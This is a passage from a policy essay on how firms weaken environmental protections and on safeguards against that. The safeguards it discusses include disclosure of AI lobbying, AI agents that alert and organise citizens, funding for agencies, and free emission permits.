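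The looser rule mostly avoids this problem, because an agent only has to recognise that it is asking an official to change or interpret a rule. It can then name its client and record who gave the instruction, whether the request is for stricter or looser limits. Congress could probably require this. A law that let AI systems argue for stricter limits but not looser ones would favour one viewpoint, and courts almost always reject such laws.

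Firms can get round either rule by retraining an open-weight model to ignore the restriction. Models small enough to run on a laptop can already persuade people well. Still, if the best systems refused to help, a firm's costs would rise and its odds of winning a lobbying contest would fall. That would not be an improvement if the firm were right about the environmental rule in dispute.

### AI that represents citizens

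Weak opposition is the main reason firms win quiet disputes, so some proposals would strengthen the public's side. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) suggests that AI agents could take part in lawmaking for people who lack the time. An agent that knew its user's preferences could attend local hearings on the user's behalf, and later state and federal ones. In a more modest version, the agent would only alert its user to decisions that affect them.

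The same idea would work for agency rules. An agent could read every permit notice in a county and tell a resident that a gas plant half a mile away has applied to run as a minor source. The resident would still decide whether to object.

A resident who is alerted to the plant may still free ride by leaving the work to others. Caputo also imagines agents making contracts over sums too small for a person to bother with, such as payments from advertisers for visiting a website. Residents' agents could use such contracts to make conditional pledges, in which each person pays only if enough others do.

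In the earlier example, a firm had $1 billion at stake and each of a million residents had $5,000. Suppose a campaign goes ahead only if 200,000 residents pledge. Their combined stake then equals the firm's, so the odds are even, and each side spends $250 million.

| | Expected loss from the looser rule | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | About $5,000 | $0 | About $5,000 |
| Campaign, resident who pledged | $2,500 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
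| Campaign, resident who did not | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |

If exactly 200,000 people have pledged, each has a reason to stay in, because if one leaves, the campaign collapses and that person's expected loss rises from $3,750 to $5,000. But everyone would prefer to be among the 800,000 who pay nothing. The residents' agents could draw lots to decide who pays. The economist Alex Tabarrok has proposed another solution, in which an organiser promises a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the target is missed.

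These agents would have to be loyal to their users, but many people would get them from large companies with interests of their own. An agent might also guess its user's views wrongly, or help overwhelm officials with comments. Caputo accepts that people may not want AI to replace their own participation entirely. The alert-only version avoids that worry and fits California's new law on AI comments.

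Funding people to represent the public already works in utility regulation. Most American states pay an office to represent households when utilities ask to raise their prices. California also makes utilities cover the costs of outside groups whose evidence contributes substantially to a decision by its utility regulator. An environmental agency could likewise make permit applicants cover the costs of neighbourhood groups. Applicants would object to funding their opponents, but paying only groups that provide useful evidence would discourage empty objections.

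### Agencies that can check

Agencies need their own measurements and the staff to interpret them. An independent blood survey did more to end the argument over leaded petrol than legal briefs did. Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has required large polluters to pay fees that cover the cost of the permit system, so that permitting does not depend on each year's budget. Many states charge per ton of pollution, so their income falls as the air gets cleaner, even though the plants still need inspecting. A fee per plant would prevent cleaner air from reducing that income.

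Money and software do not help if an agency's leaders do not want to use them. EPA said in July 2025 that its workforce was falling from 16,155 to 12,448 and it was closing its research office. Fees that go to state agencies spread this risk, because a federal administration cannot dismiss state inspectors.

### Bills that win over opponents

Based on the failure of the Waxman-Markey climate bill, Meng and Rode advise legislators to give free emission permits to the firms most likely to lobby effectively against such a bill.

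Suppose a cap would cost one company $1 billion, and its supporters value it at $1 billion. In the simple contest, the company blocks the cap half the time. If the bill gives the company permits worth $600 million, it stands to lose only $400 million, and its chance of blocking the bill falls to 29%. Total emissions stay the same, because the cap sets them. The company still has a reason to pollute less, since it can sell any permit it does not use.

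Congress did much the same in 1990, when it gave power plants most of their sulphur dioxide allowances free. Waxman-Markey would also have given away most of its permits at first, but it failed. Meng and Rode's advice is therefore about who gets the permits more than how many there are. AI could help with this, because the kind of model a lobbyist would use to estimate what an amendment is worth could also help a bill's drafters identify the firms that stood to lose most.

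Free permits reward firms for opposing a bill, so a firm that expects them has a reason to exaggerate its losses. They can also produce windfalls. When the European Union gave power companies free carbon permits in 2005, many of them raised electricity prices as if they had paid for the permits. From 2013, the EU made most power companies buy their permits. A bill can limit both problems by allocating permits according to past output, which a firm cannot change by claiming larger losses. It can also set a date when the free permits end, though firms will then have a reason to lobby over that date.

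The table shows how each safeguard affects the three routes by which a firm can weaken a protection.

| Safeguard | Statute | Agency | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional environmental right | Blocks repeal below the guaranteed level | Can overturn rules and permits | Gives judges a text, which they can read narrowly |
| Non-regression rule in a statute | Does not bind the legislature | Blocks weaker rules | Gives opponents grounds to sue |
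| Treaties and the 2025 climate opinion | Make repeal a possible breach of international law | Little effect in the United States | Useful mainly in other countries |
| Ban on corporate election spending | Reduces campaign money | No direct effect | Reduces spending on judges' elections |
| Disclosure of AI lobbying | Exposes who asked for a provision | Exposes who asked for guidance or an exemption | No effect |
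| Verified comments | Little effect | Stop impersonation but not recruitment | No effect |
| Limits on AI agents | Slow or expose lobbying | Slow or expose requests to officials | No effect unless they also cover lawsuits |
| AI representation of citizens | Alerts and organises voters | Helps residents to comment in time | Helps residents to find violations |
| Better-equipped agencies | Supply independent evidence | Check firms' claims | Defend rules against more challenges |
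| Free permits for likely opponents | Weaken opposition to a new limit | Little effect | Leave firms with less reason to sue |
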